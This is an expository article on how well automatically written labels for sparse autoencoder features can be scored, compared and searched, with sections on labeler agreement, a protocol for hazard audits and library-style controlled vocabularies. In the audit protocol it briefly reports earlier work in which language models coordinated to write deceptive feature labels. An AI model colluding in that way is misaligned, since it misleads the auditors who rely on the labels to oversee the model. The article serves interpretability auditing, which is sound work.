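A judge can sometimes get a high score without using the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for 500 random features of GPT-2. The firing excerpts are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the strongest token is the ninth, in the middle. The marks on silent excerpts almost never fall there. A rule that ignores the label and accepts an excerpt whenever the ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

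The 0.979 score depends on marks that Chen rebuilt from the pipeline's code, because Neuronpedia didn't store which tokens were marked. If the marks on silent excerpts were in random places instead, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models could be due to chance. A second rule, which uses only the number of marks and not their positions, scored 0.969. Silent excerpts averaged 3.6 marks and firing ones averaged 1.9.

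It isn't clear that the language models took either shortcut. For each of three judges, Chen found only 16 excerpts where the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer, and the judges usually got those right. That is too few to establish whether the judges follow the rule, and we also don't know whether they respond to the number of marks. But if a rule that ignores the label can score 0.969, a score of 0.838 is weak evidence that the label is good.

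Chen also tested labels on ordinary passages, cut so that the token that activated the feature most could be anywhere in the passage. The judge was Jev, a commercial model that picks from fixed answers instead of writing text. Its average simulation score was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among features, so the labels carried real information. Jev had scored 0.478 on Neuronpedia's excerpts. Some of that difference may come from the position of the strongest token, but the two sets of excerpts also differed in length and in how much of the text activated the feature. Features that scored well on one set mostly scored well on the other, so comparing two features is safer than relying on either score alone.

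The current version of EleutherAI's software no longer centers the excerpts by default, but it always marks the same position in silent ones, and a rule based on that position scores 0.978. The software also tests each label on 50 excerpts, 10 of which the labeler has already seen, so the test isn't fully independent. Detection without marks avoids the marking problem, but its silent excerpts are still easy. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score that a rule can get without the label.

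### Random models and random dictionaries

A high score shows that a label predicts where a feature fires, which is possible even if the model has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues saw this in some features of a GPT-2 with random weights, and Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied it more widely in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions were close in the largest models and further apart in the smallest. When the researchers replaced each occurrence of a token with different random numbers in the input to a trained model, the scores fell to about chance.

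In random models, features in both early and late layers tended to fire on one word or a few, but in trained models, features in later layers were less tied to particular words, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas. A likely reason for the similar scores is that even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "Tuesday", and the label "the word Tuesday" will be correct.

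This matters for an audit because many hazards have distinctive names. A feature that fires on the name of a nerve agent could have a perfect label and score even if the model has learned nothing about the substance.

Korznikov and colleagues randomized the dictionary instead of the model. In one of their baselines, every feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). This baseline's average detection score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE of the same type.

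This result is less damaging to SAEs than it sounds. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the direction of any given concept. A feature can therefore keep a similarity of 0.8 to its random start and still have a similarity of 0.6 to the concept, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Training could also change which texts activate each feature, and labels describe those texts. When Korznikov and colleagues randomized this instead, by freezing the encoder's weights, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Detection scores do drop when activation patterns are mostly arbitrary, but they are weak evidence of whether the model uses a feature's direction.

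Other measures of a dictionary's quality can mislead in a similar way. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. The SAEs they trained on it accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common.

### Newer labelers

Several methods from 2026 try to improve the labels by using more than a summary of example texts. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a labeler on feedback from the model under study. The researchers insert a feature's direction into the labeler's activations and have it write several candidate labels. Another language model writes texts to fit each candidate, and the researchers measure how strongly those texts activate the feature. They then train the labeler to prefer the candidate whose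 texts activate the feature most strongly over a plausible one that scores lower, and repeat the process once with the improved labeler.

The main test works the same way. A model writes new texts from a label, and the score is the percentage of those texts that activate the feature. The results below are for the second of the two layers that He and colleagues tested in each model.

| Model | Neuronpedia's default labels | Labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
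|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.8% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 16.2% | 18.8% | 26.6% |

GPT-4o mini wrote the default labels. For the two smaller models, using a stronger language model to write the labels accounts for most of the improvement, and SAEExplainer's training adds three to five percentage points. For the largest model, even the best labels led to a text that activated the feature only about a quarter of the time. SAEExplainer has an advantage in this test because its training rewards nearly what the test measures. The reward depends only on the text that activates the feature most strongly, so it may favor labels that describe the feature's strongest trigger and omit weaker ones.

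In one example from He and colleagues, the default label for a Gemma feature was about coding syntax and web development, and a text written from it didn't activate the feature. SAEExplainer's label named the programming language Dart and some of its core components, and a text written from that label activated the feature very strongly. Someone searching for "Dart" could find the feature only by the second label. More specific labels also reduced how often unrelated features had similar descriptions, from 15.9% of cases to 3.7%.

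Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, fine-tune a language model on up to 48,000 features with good Neuronpedia labels. The model then labels new features from their directions alone, without example texts. This could help with rare hazards, where texts that activate the relevant features are hard to find. In the best setup, the new labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% to 80% of test features, depending on the test set, compared with 1% to 3% before fine-tuning. This agreement doesn't establish that the labels are accurate, because a model trained on Neuronpedia's labels can learn their mistakes. The test sets also included only features that already had good labels from example texts, so the method is untested on features without them, where an auditor would need it most.

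Researchers can also read a feature's description directly from the weights. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) calculate which input tokens a feature's encoder responds to and which output tokens its direction promotes. They count a feature as readable if its top tokens are close in spelling and meaning and stand out clearly from the rest. About a quarter of features in two Gemma 2 models were readable on the output side, although that share depends on the thresholds they chose. In a Gemma and a Llama model, switching off a readable feature changed the model's score for the feature's top token more than switching off a comparable unreadable feature did in 88% to 100% of pairs. The method needs no text or labeler and gives evidence about what a feature does to the output, but it finds no clear cluster of words for the other three quarters of features.

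Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues had earlier combined the two approaches by giving a labeling model the tokens that a feature promotes. This can help with features that can't be understood from the texts they fire on. One that EleutherAI examined fires on assorted punctuation and words like "of" and "the", but it promotes "her", "she" and "herself". "Promotes female pronouns" is a good label for it, but that label would get a poor detection score because it describes the feature's effect, while the judge has to predict where the feature fires. An audit that kept only labels with high detection scores would therefore lose some of the entries that most directly describe what the model does.

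### What an average score means for a rare hazard

Researchers usually score a random sample of features. Korznikov and colleagues used 200 per dictionary, and Heap and colleagues used 100. Suppose a catalog has a million features, of which 20 concern serious hazards. A random sample of 200 has about a 0.4% chance of including any of them. Scoring every feature would hardly help if the auditor looked only at the average. If all 20 hazard labels were useless and scored 0.5, while the others averaged 0.9, the overall average would fall by less than 0.00001.

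Rare features are also harder to score. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe an imaginary feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, on about 0.01% of tokens. A random set of test texts will probably contain neither, in which case a judge who always answers "doesn't fire" will be right every time, whatever the label is. Most pipelines avoid this by deliberately collecting excerpts where the feature fires, but they have to find those excerpts first. Paulo and colleagues collected theirs from ten million tokens, and a feature that fires once in a billion tokens has only about a 1% chance of firing in a sample of that size.

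Zhang and Wang propose scoring separate groups of features instead of one random sample. They group features by how much they contribute to the total activation, and ask a judge to rank three texts by how strongly each activates a given feature. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge was right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contribute most, and 64.1% for the rest. The quarter that contributes least had the highest scores in five of the seven SAE designs. These results are mildly reassuring about rare features, but the test needs texts that activate a feature at different strengths, so it can't score a feature that almost never fires.

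An auditor could use this approach to score hazard-related features as a separate group. The auditor could find these features by running texts about a known hazard through the model and noting which features fire before reading their labels. This would be better than searching the labels, which would miss features with bland ones. If a feature that fires on methods for making a pathogen more contagious is labeled "laboratory procedures", the auditor may have found a failure that an ordinary detection score would probably not reveal. Testing the feature on near misses, such as harmless protocols from the same kind of laboratory, would show whether the label is too broad or the feature responds to laboratory work in general.

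## Whether labelers agree and how to measure it

If one labeler calls a feature "computer security" and another calls it "attacks on power plants", a search for power plants finds the feature only in the second labeler's catalog. Librarians have studied this problem in document indexes since at least the 1960s. They call agreement between people who index the same document inter-indexer consistency, and one person's agreement with their own earlier work intra-indexer consistency. *A study of indexer consistency* (Hurwitz, 1969) tested intra-indexer consistency by having indexers index the same book chapters twice, four to six months apart.

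Suppose one indexer assigns $A$ terms to a document, another assigns $B$, and $C$ of the terms are the same. Hooper's measure, which dates from 1965, is the number of shared terms divided by the number of different terms that either indexer used:

$$H = \frac{C}{A + B - C}$$

The measure from Rolling (1981), in *Indexing consistency, quality and efficiency*, divides the shared terms by the average number of terms per indexer:

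$$R = \frac{2C}{A + B}$$

If one indexer assigns 10 terms, the other assigns 8, and they share 6, Hooper's measure is 6/12, or 50%, and Rolling's is 12/18, or 67%. For any one document, $R = 2H/(1+H)$, where $R$ is Rolling's measure and $H$ is Hooper's, so Rolling's figure is higher except at 0% and 100%, where the two are equal. A score of 60% on one measure therefore isn't comparable to 60% on the other.

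### How often trained indexers agree

Funk and Reid (1983), in *Indexing consistency in MEDLINE*, compared the two sets of terms for 760 articles, from 42 journal issues, that the US National Library of Medicine had indexed twice in its database of medical articles. Agreement by Hooper's measure, as listed in *12 years on* (Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman, 2017), was 74.7% for required tags such as "Male", 56.6% for places, and 48.2% for the main subject headings, such as "Lung". Indexers agreed more on an article's central concepts than on its minor points.

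PsycINFO, a database of psychology literature, gave similar results. *Interindexer consistency in PsychINFO* (Leininger, 2000) compared 60 records that staff had accidentally processed twice between 1996 and 1998. Average consistency across five kinds of comparison was 50.4% by Hooper's measure and 60.83% by Rolling's.

Agreement was lower for pictures. Vaughan Hughes and Rafferty (2011), in *Inter‐indexer consistency in graphic materials indexing at the National Library of Wales*, had different indexers at the library assign subject terms to the same images. An indexer assigned 3.8 terms per image on average, and consistency between indexers ranged from 10.8% to 48.0%. This was a small study at one institution, but its low figures aren't unusual. Golub, Soergel and colleagues (2016), in *A framework for evaluating automatic indexing or classification*, cite a 1984 review of 57 studies in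 which consistency ranged from 4% to 84% and only 18 studies found more than 50%.

The indexers in all three studies chose terms from a fixed list. Feature labelers write in their own words, so counting only identical terms would understate their agreement. Even with a shared list, measured agreement depends heavily on how strictly terms are compared. In *A Study of Indexing Consistency Between Library of Congress and British Library*, Tonta (1991) compared the two libraries' subject headings for 82 books and found 16% agreement when headings had to match exactly, but 36% when partial matches counted.

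*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure of agreement between free-text labels. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labeled all 16,384 features in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. Software splits each label into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each label is worth one point, divided equally among its phrases. A phrase keeps its full share if all three labelers expressed the idea, half if two did, and nothing if only one did. The consensus score is the sum of the shares kept, divided by three.

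Suppose all three labels mention computer security, two also mention power plants, and the third also mentions passwords. A phrase earns half a point for each pair of labels that share it, so computer security contributes 1.5 points, power plants contribute 0.5, and passwords contribute nothing. Dividing the total of 2 points by the three pairs gives a score of 0.67. Even with this seemingly decent score, a search for power plants would miss the feature in one of the three catalogs.

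### Agreement without accuracy

Agreement between labelers doesn't necessarily mean their labels are good, though it is a natural sign of quality to look for when features have no answer key. Cooper (1969), in *Is interindexer consistency a hobgoblin?*, constructed a counterexample to the idea that consistency indicates quality. He concluded that consistency figures would reveal little about quality until someone worked out how the two are related. Hjørland (2006), in *Consistency in Knowledge Organization*, points out that indexers can be consistently bad by relying too much on titles. Feature labelers could likewise agree on bad labels by naming the most obvious word in the excerpts.

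Rolling distinguished consistency from quality (whether the terms accurately represent a document) and effectiveness (whether searchers find the document whenever it is relevant). According to Golub and colleagues, Rolling found that the three don't necessarily rise together, but still suggested using consistency to judge working systems that have no correct set of terms to compare against. That is reasonable for human indexers, who at least bring their own reading and experience to each document, but riskier for programs. MEDLINE's automated indexer applies one method to every article, and Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025) warn in *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* that its omissions may compromise searches.

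Disagreement between labelers tells us more about their accuracy than agreement does. Suppose two labelers each answer 100 yes/no questions about whether a feature responds to a given hazard, and they disagree on 40. One of them is wrong on each of those 40, so at least 40 of their 200 answers are wrong, an average error rate of at least 20%. If they agree on all 100, their error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. This reasoning applies only to questions with one right answer. Two differently worded labels can both be accurate, just as an article can be indexed correctly in more than one way.

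### Why language models may make the same mistakes

Language-model labelers can make the same mistakes because they are trained on much of the same internet text and in similar ways. For example, two of them might both label excerpts about making a virus more contagious as "laboratory procedures" because that topic is more common. They also usually receive excerpts chosen by the same rule, so they all miss whatever the rule leaves out.

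When labelers make the same errors, they agree more often, but the answers they agree on are less reliable. Suppose two labelers each get 20% of yes/no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of questions (both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%), and about 6% of their shared answers are wrong. If they make the same errors, they agree on every question, and 20% of their shared answers are wrong.

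Real models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one benchmark, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different developers, so upgrading every labeler won't necessarily fix the problem. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 10 yes/no properties of 300 writing systems and found 172 items that all four got wrong, which a majority vote could not have corrected.

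Some of the evidence that models make the same errors is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without having learned anything in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes.

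Shared training doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), seven models annotated descriptions of rituals for six kinds of synchronized behavior, such as marching or singing together. The models agreed with each other less than human coders did on all six. None of these experiments used feature labels, so an auditor can't use them to estimate how often labelers will share a mistake about a hazard. They do show that an auditor can't treat three matching labels as three independent confirmations.

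### Unstable scores are not the same as disagreement

An auditor might try to settle a disagreement by keeping the label with the higher score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested how stable those scores are. It used features from two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the labeling process at a time: the text collection, the random choice of excerpts, the labeling model (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini), or the wording of a finished label.

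They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. At 1, every feature keeps its score when the process changes. Near 0, a feature's score tells you almost nothing about what it would get next time. The results for detection, the most stable of the four scores they tested, were:

| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
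|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random choice of excerpts | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Labeling model | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Choosing different excerpts from the same text reduced agreement far more than switching to another labeling model. This was not visible in the averages. Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, while the scores of individual features rose and fell. Van der Ben and colleagues also used Hooper's formula (the Jaccard index) to compare the ten best-scoring features from different draws of excerpts. For detection, the lists overlapped about as much as random lists would.

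Part of this instability probably comes from the small test size. Each detection score used at most 10 excerpts that activate the feature and 10 that don't, so changing one verdict can move the score by 0.05. The wording result may also be too favorable, because the same model wrote the paraphrases and judged them.

The experiment used the same labeling prompt and judge throughout, although earlier work that van der Ben and colleagues summarize found that both affect scores. In the fuzzing runs Chen examined, the average score was 0.864 with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge and 0.812 with Llama 3.1 70B.

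The labels stayed similar in meaning, according to two automatic measures of text similarity, even when their scores changed a lot, so the score changes don't show that labelers disagree about what features mean. But similar text doesn't guarantee that labelers agree on what an auditor needs to know. An automatic measure may rate "preventing the spread of a virus" and "increasing the spread of a virus" as close because they share a topic and most of their words. The safest conclusion is that label scores and agreement between labelers need to be measured separately, and that a score from one draw of excerpts is a poor way to choose between two labels.

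### Why 99.99% agreement can be poor

Agreement is easy to overstate when hazards are rare. Suppose two labelers review the same one million features and each flag 100 as hazardous, with 50 features on both lists. They disagree on the 100 features that only one of them flagged, so their raw agreement, the share of features on which they give the same answer, is 99.99%.

Hooper's measure gives 50/150, or 33%, and Rolling's gives 100/200, or 50%. These figures are much closer to what the auditor cares about, because an auditor with only the first labeler's catalog would miss 50 of the features that the second labeler considered hazardous.

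Raw agreement is so high because both labelers leave 999,850 features unflagged, nearly all of them easy cases such as punctuation or baseball. If the labelers had no flagged features in common, raw agreement would still be 99.98%. Adding another million harmless features would raise the actual figure from 99.99% to 99.995%, even though the labelers would be no better at recognizing hazards. Hooper's and Rolling's measures wouldn't change, because they ignore features that neither labeler flags.

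Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from labelers who flag the same numbers of features at random, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this example, each labeler flags a share of 0.0001, so

$$p_e = 0.0001^2 + 0.9999^2 = 0.99980002$$

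and kappa is (0.9999 − 0.99980002)/(1 − 0.99980002), or about 0.50.

That is almost the same as Rolling's measure, because two random lists of 100 would share only 0.01 features on average, so there is almost no chance agreement to correct for. The two measures differ more when flags are common. If both labelers flagged half of the million features at random, they would share about 250,000 of them. Rolling's measure would again be 50%, but kappa would be 0. An auditor who sees only Rolling's 50% can't tell these two cases apart.

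A comparison in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) gives results close to those in the invented example. A language model and a panel of three psychologists independently judged 723 candidate features. The model kept 286 and the psychologists kept 138, with 103 in common. Hooper's measure is 32% and Rolling's is 49%. Raw agreement is about 70%, but kappa is only 0.31 because so many candidates were kept that chance accounts for much of the overlap. The model kept three quarters of the features that the psychologists kept, but they rejected nearly two thirds of its choices.

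Kappa can also be higher when raw agreement is lower. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two people judged the interpretations of 40 features as pass or fail and agreed on 92.5% of them. This gave a kappa of 0.826, which indicates much better agreement than the 99.99% above. Specialists still disagree about which measure is best, but *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports that almost all of them consider raw agreement the most flawed. No measure of agreement, including kappa, can detect an error that both labelers make.

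### A protocol for audits

Agreement figures for a whole catalog can hide trouble with specialized topics. *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* reports that MEDLINE's human indexers wrongly classed only about 5% of articles as randomized controlled trials. But 46.7% of the articles indexed as "Adaptive Clinical Trial", a much more specific category, didn't belong there. An audit should therefore measure agreement on hazard-related features separately. One way to do it is as follows:

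1. The auditor assembles a test set without relying on any single labeler. It includes the features that fire on texts about known hazards, every feature that any labeler flags, and a random sample of the rest. It also includes some features whose meaning researchers have already established by experiment, to serve as an answer key.
2. At least three language models from different developers label the set, without seeing each other's labels. The model under audit isn't one of them. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models coordinated to write deceptive labels.
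3. Each model labels every feature three times from the same excerpts and three times from new ones. If its labels vary even with the same excerpts, the model is inconsistent with itself. If they vary only with new excerpts, each set of excerpts is too small or too narrow to pin down the feature.
4. Each model then answers a fixed yes/no question for each type of hazard, such as whether the feature responds specifically to methods for making a pathogen more contagious.
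5. For every pair of models and every type of hazard, the auditor publishes $A$, $B$, $C$ and the number of features compared, along with Hooper's measure, Rolling's measure and kappa. Readers who prefer another measure can calculate it from the counts.

Labeling a million-feature dictionary 18 times is affordable, at roughly $3,600 (about $200 per round), although stronger labeling models would cost more. The small number of hazard-related features limits how precisely agreement can be measured more than cost does. If two labelers agree on 15 of 20 such features, the observed agreement rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%.

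More than one human expert should check at least part of the set. Kim and colleagues measured kappas between 0.481 and 0.663 among three interpretability researchers who sorted features by whether their labels were adequate and, if not, what had gone wrong. The researchers differed mainly in how strict they were about accepting labels. Combining their judgments gave better results than using any one researcher's, mostly because together they had inspected more features by hand.

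The experts should also read the excerpts before the machine-written labels. One of the three read the labelers' consensus first and later reversed three decisions. MEDLINE has a similar problem on a larger scale. In a group of journals where a program does the first round of indexing, the program and human indexers had 54% agreement by Hooper's measure, close to the 55% that Funk and Reid found between human indexers. But Mork and colleagues explain that the indexers for those journals start from the program's terms and correct them, so some of that agreement probably comes from indexers leaving its terms unchanged.

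When labelers disagree about a hazard, the auditor should investigate every feature that any of them flagged. In the million-feature example, that means 150 features instead of the 50 on both lists. At half an hour each, the extra 100 would take 50 hours, which would be worth spending if one of them points to a weapons capability. The auditor should also test some of the features that all the labelers dismissed, using the answer key and texts written to activate them, because mistakes that all the labelers share won't show up as disagreements.

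## Duplicate labels and the case for a controlled vocabulary

Even when three labelers correctly agree that a feature responds to computer security, their label may not help an auditor much, because hundreds of other features may have the same one. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this a collision. A search for the label still finds the feature, but the auditor has to pick it out from all the others that match. If 300 features have the label "computer security" and only one of them fires on attacks on power plants, checking them all at half an hour each takes 150 hours.

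### How often experts reuse a label

McCann reanalyzed 722 features that Samuel Marks and colleagues had labeled by hand for an earlier project. The features come from SAEs for two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The 722 features had only 235 different labels. Of these features, 129 had a unique label, and the other 593, or 82.1%, shared theirs with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features.

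McCann also measured, in bits, how far a label narrows down which feature it belongs to. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question that rules out half of the candidates. Picking one feature out of $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits, which is 9.50 bits for 722 features. If $n_a$ features share the label $a$, someone who reads that label still needs $\log_2 n_a$ bits to identify the right one. On average, the labels therefore supply

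$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

With eight features and four labels, each used twice, this gives 3 − 1 = 2 bits. For the 722 features it gives 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits, or 70% of what a reader needs to identify a feature. The missing 2.85 bits are an average, equivalent to a choice among about seven features, since $2^{2.85} \approx 7.2$. The number of candidates varies widely between labels. A unique label leaves only one, while "plural nouns" leaves 101 and alone accounts for about a third of the missing bits.

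An ordinary catalog might have fewer duplicate labels. These features come from many layers and four kinds of model component, and 60 of the 106 repeated labels appear in more than one layer. Two features in different layers may both deserve the label "plural nouns", and an auditor who searches one layer at a time would see only one of them. The collection is also skewed toward grammar, where the number of possible labels is limited. All 15 of the most common labels are about grammar, and none concerns a hazard. The counts are also slightly puzzling, because McCann lists 470 features for one model and 277 for the other, 747 in total, and mentions only one duplicate.

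The figures are too low in another way, because McCann counts only labels that match word for word. "Promotes plural verbs" (18 features), "predicts plural verbs" (14) and "promotes plural verb forms" (9) count as three labels, though they seem to mean the same thing.

McCann expects machine-written labels to collide even more than the experts' labels did, but hasn't measured this. Language models usually write more than the three words the experts' labels averaged, so exact duplicates may well be rarer, but longer labels can still be interchangeable.

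### Scoring a label against its neighbors

A detection score doesn't show whether other features share the same label. The judge sees one feature's label and some texts, and the score depends on where that feature fires. A developer could give the same label to 300 other features without changing the first feature's score. McCann proves a narrower version, in which two features that share a label and fire on exactly the same test texts must get the same score. Real features rarely meet that condition, but the general point doesn't depend on it.

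The blind spot is probably worst for rare hazards. Random texts contain enough plural nouns to show that a label about them is vague, but they contain almost nothing about power plant controllers, so a vague label about those would probably go unnoticed.

McCann proposes a discrimination score, which tests whether a label separates a feature from its closest neighbors:

1. Find the features that fire on nearly the same texts as the feature in question.
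2. For each neighbor, collect pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates the feature but not the neighbor, and the other activates the neighbor but not the feature.
3. Give a judge the feature's label and ask how likely the feature is to fire on each text.
4. Count the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher probability to the text that really activates the feature.

Suppose the nearest neighbor of the power plant feature fires on text about routine maintenance of the same equipment. The label "computer security" fits both kinds of text about equally, so the judge has to guess and the score is about 0.5. "Attacks on power plants" fits only one kind and should score close to 1. Ma and colleagues use similar near misses, but here each counterexample belongs to a particular neighbor, so the auditor can also use a low score to identify which entries are easy to confuse.

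With eight neighbors and four pairs for each, McCann estimates that the test would take about 32 times as much compute as a detection score. That is a lot for a million features but very little for the few hundred that labelers flag as hazardous. McCann hasn't run the test with a judge, and the results could depend on the choice of neighbors.

McCann's alternative is to divide each detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would drop below 0.01. This needs no new judging, but it's crude because it also lowers the scores of correct labels when several layers really do contain the same concept, and a labeler could avoid the penalty by writing "nouns in the plural".

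### What a controlled vocabulary adds

Rewording labels to make them unique creates the opposite problem, in which one concept has many names. Meng and colleagues describe a feature that fires on the word "forever". Neuronpedia labels it "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while Meng and colleagues' own labeler wrote "forever", so an exact search for one label misses the other.

The usual remedy in libraries is a controlled vocabulary, which is a fixed list of terms that indexers may assign. A thesaurus is a controlled vocabulary that also records how the terms relate to each other. An invented entry for a feature catalog might look like this:

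| Part of the entry | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred term | Attacks on industrial control systems | The one form that labelers assign |
| Used for | Power plant hacking; factory hacking; sabotage of industrial controllers | Redirects people who use other words |
| Broader term | Cyberattacks | Lets a search for all cyberattacks include this term |
| Narrower terms | Attacks on power grids; attacks on water systems | Allows a more exact label where one fits |
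| Related term | Industrial automation | Points to a harmless subject that labelers may confuse with this one |
| Scope note | For features that respond to text about damaging or taking over equipment through its control software. Not for routine maintenance or defense. | Sets the boundary |

A controlled vocabulary doesn't prevent collisions, and it can add to them. For example, the three labels about plural verbs would merge into one term shared by 41 features. A set of $k$ labels can supply at most $\log_2 k$ bits. Identifying one feature among a million takes about 20 bits, but if each feature gets one term, a list of 1,000 terms supplies at most about 10, which leaves about 1,000 features per term on average.

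The solution is to give each feature several terms. A list of 1,000 terms allows about 166 million different sets of three. Librarians have used this idea since the early 1950s, when Mortimer Taube, a US government librarian, found that about 40,000 subject headings were combinations of only some 7,000 words. He then proposed indexing by single words and letting the searcher combine them (Cleverdon, 1991, *The Significance of the Cranfield Tests on Index Languages*). In a feature catalog, an auditor could search for every feature that has both "cyberattacks" and "power grids".

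### Whether controlled terms find more

Cleverdon ran the best-known tests of such systems at Cranfield, an aeronautics college in England. In the first, indexers described 18,000 papers in four ways, including a traditional classification and Taube's single words. Searchers then worked through 1,200 questions, each written from one paper in the collection, and a search succeeded if it found that paper. All four systems succeeded 74% to 82% of the time, with Taube's slightly ahead. Only about one failure in 20 was related to the system. Most of the rest came from human mistakes in indexing, searching or clerical work.

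The second test used 1,400 papers and 29 index languages, meaning different rules for which terms to use and which to treat as equivalent. Cleverdon ranked them by normalized recall, a measure that is higher when relevant papers come earlier in the results:

| Index language | Normalized recall |
|---|---|
| Single words from the papers, with word forms merged | 65.8 |
| Single words, with synonyms merged | 65.2 |
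| Single words, as they stand | 65.0 |
| Terms from an engineering thesaurus | 61.8 |
| Thesaurus terms plus their broader terms | 60.1 |
| Multi-word phrases from the papers | 44.6 |

Single words did better than anyone had expected. Cleverdon and Keen (1966) conclude in the official report, *Factors determining the performance of indexing systems. Volume 2, Test results*, that merging synonyms and word forms was the only way to improve on single words, and that any broader grouping made the results worse. Don Swanson objected that Cleverdon's method of obtaining relevance judgments had influenced the outcome, but two later checks with fresh judgments left the comparison unchanged.

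The number of terms per paper mattered about as much as the vocabulary did. Kaplan reports in *Information Retrieval From the Management Point of View* that the score for single words rose from 62.8 with 14 terms per paper to 65 with 33, then fell to 60.9 with the 60 or so words of an abstract. Expert labels of three words have far fewer terms than the 33 that scored highest. Adding more terms to a feature's entry may therefore help as much as choosing them from a better list.

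*Comparative Evaluation of the Retrieval Effectiveness of Descriptor and Free-Text Search Systems* (King, Neel and Wood, 1972) reports a similar comparison on a working database of about 365,000 documents for US intelligence analysts. For 30 real requests, the researchers searched both the thesaurus terms that indexers had assigned and the free text of the abstracts. To estimate recall, they asked each analyst to list relevant documents before the search.

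| | Recall | Precision | Documents returned per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesaurus terms | 43% | 41% | 46 |
| Free text | 66% | 25% | 118 |

Most of free text's original advantage in recall came from how broadly people searched. The free-text searches found more of the relevant documents, which matters to anyone who must not miss one, but they also returned more than twice as many documents overall. King and colleagues therefore broadened the queries step by step until both systems reached the same recall. At 75% recall, the thesaurus searches returned 140 documents on average and the free-text searches 157, a difference too small to be statistically significant with 24 searches.

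A feature catalog could easily avoid one cause of failure in the 1972 system. There, a search for a broad term didn't include documents indexed under its narrower terms, so searchers had to guess which level the indexer had chosen. Software can add the narrower terms to a search automatically. The Cranfield results suggest that this lowers precision, but an auditor looking for weapons capabilities should usually accept that.

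The comparison with free text also makes searching feature labels look more effective than it is, because an abstract has dozens of words to match and a label has perhaps ten. To get the advantage that King and colleagues found, a catalog would have to let auditors search each feature's example texts as well as its label.

Later tests didn't clearly favor any one index language. Sparck Jones notes in *Retrieval system tests 1958-1978* that researchers by then mostly assumed that index languages perform similarly, or that natural language can compete with controlled terms. Recall in one group of these tests ranged from about 3% to 100%, so no single figure can be applied to feature catalogs.

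### Whether a shared list makes labelers agree

A controlled vocabulary might still be worth having if it made labelers more consistent, but the evidence for that is mixed. *Indexing consistency* (Reich and Biever, 1991) compared how two organizations had indexed the same documents with the same thesaurus. Their terms matched only 24% of the time in one sample and 45% in the other. The organizations indexed to different depths, chose different concepts and followed different policies. The thesaurus was also very specific, which gave indexers more ways to differ. Reich and Biever concluded that searchers often need to search broadly to find enough documents.

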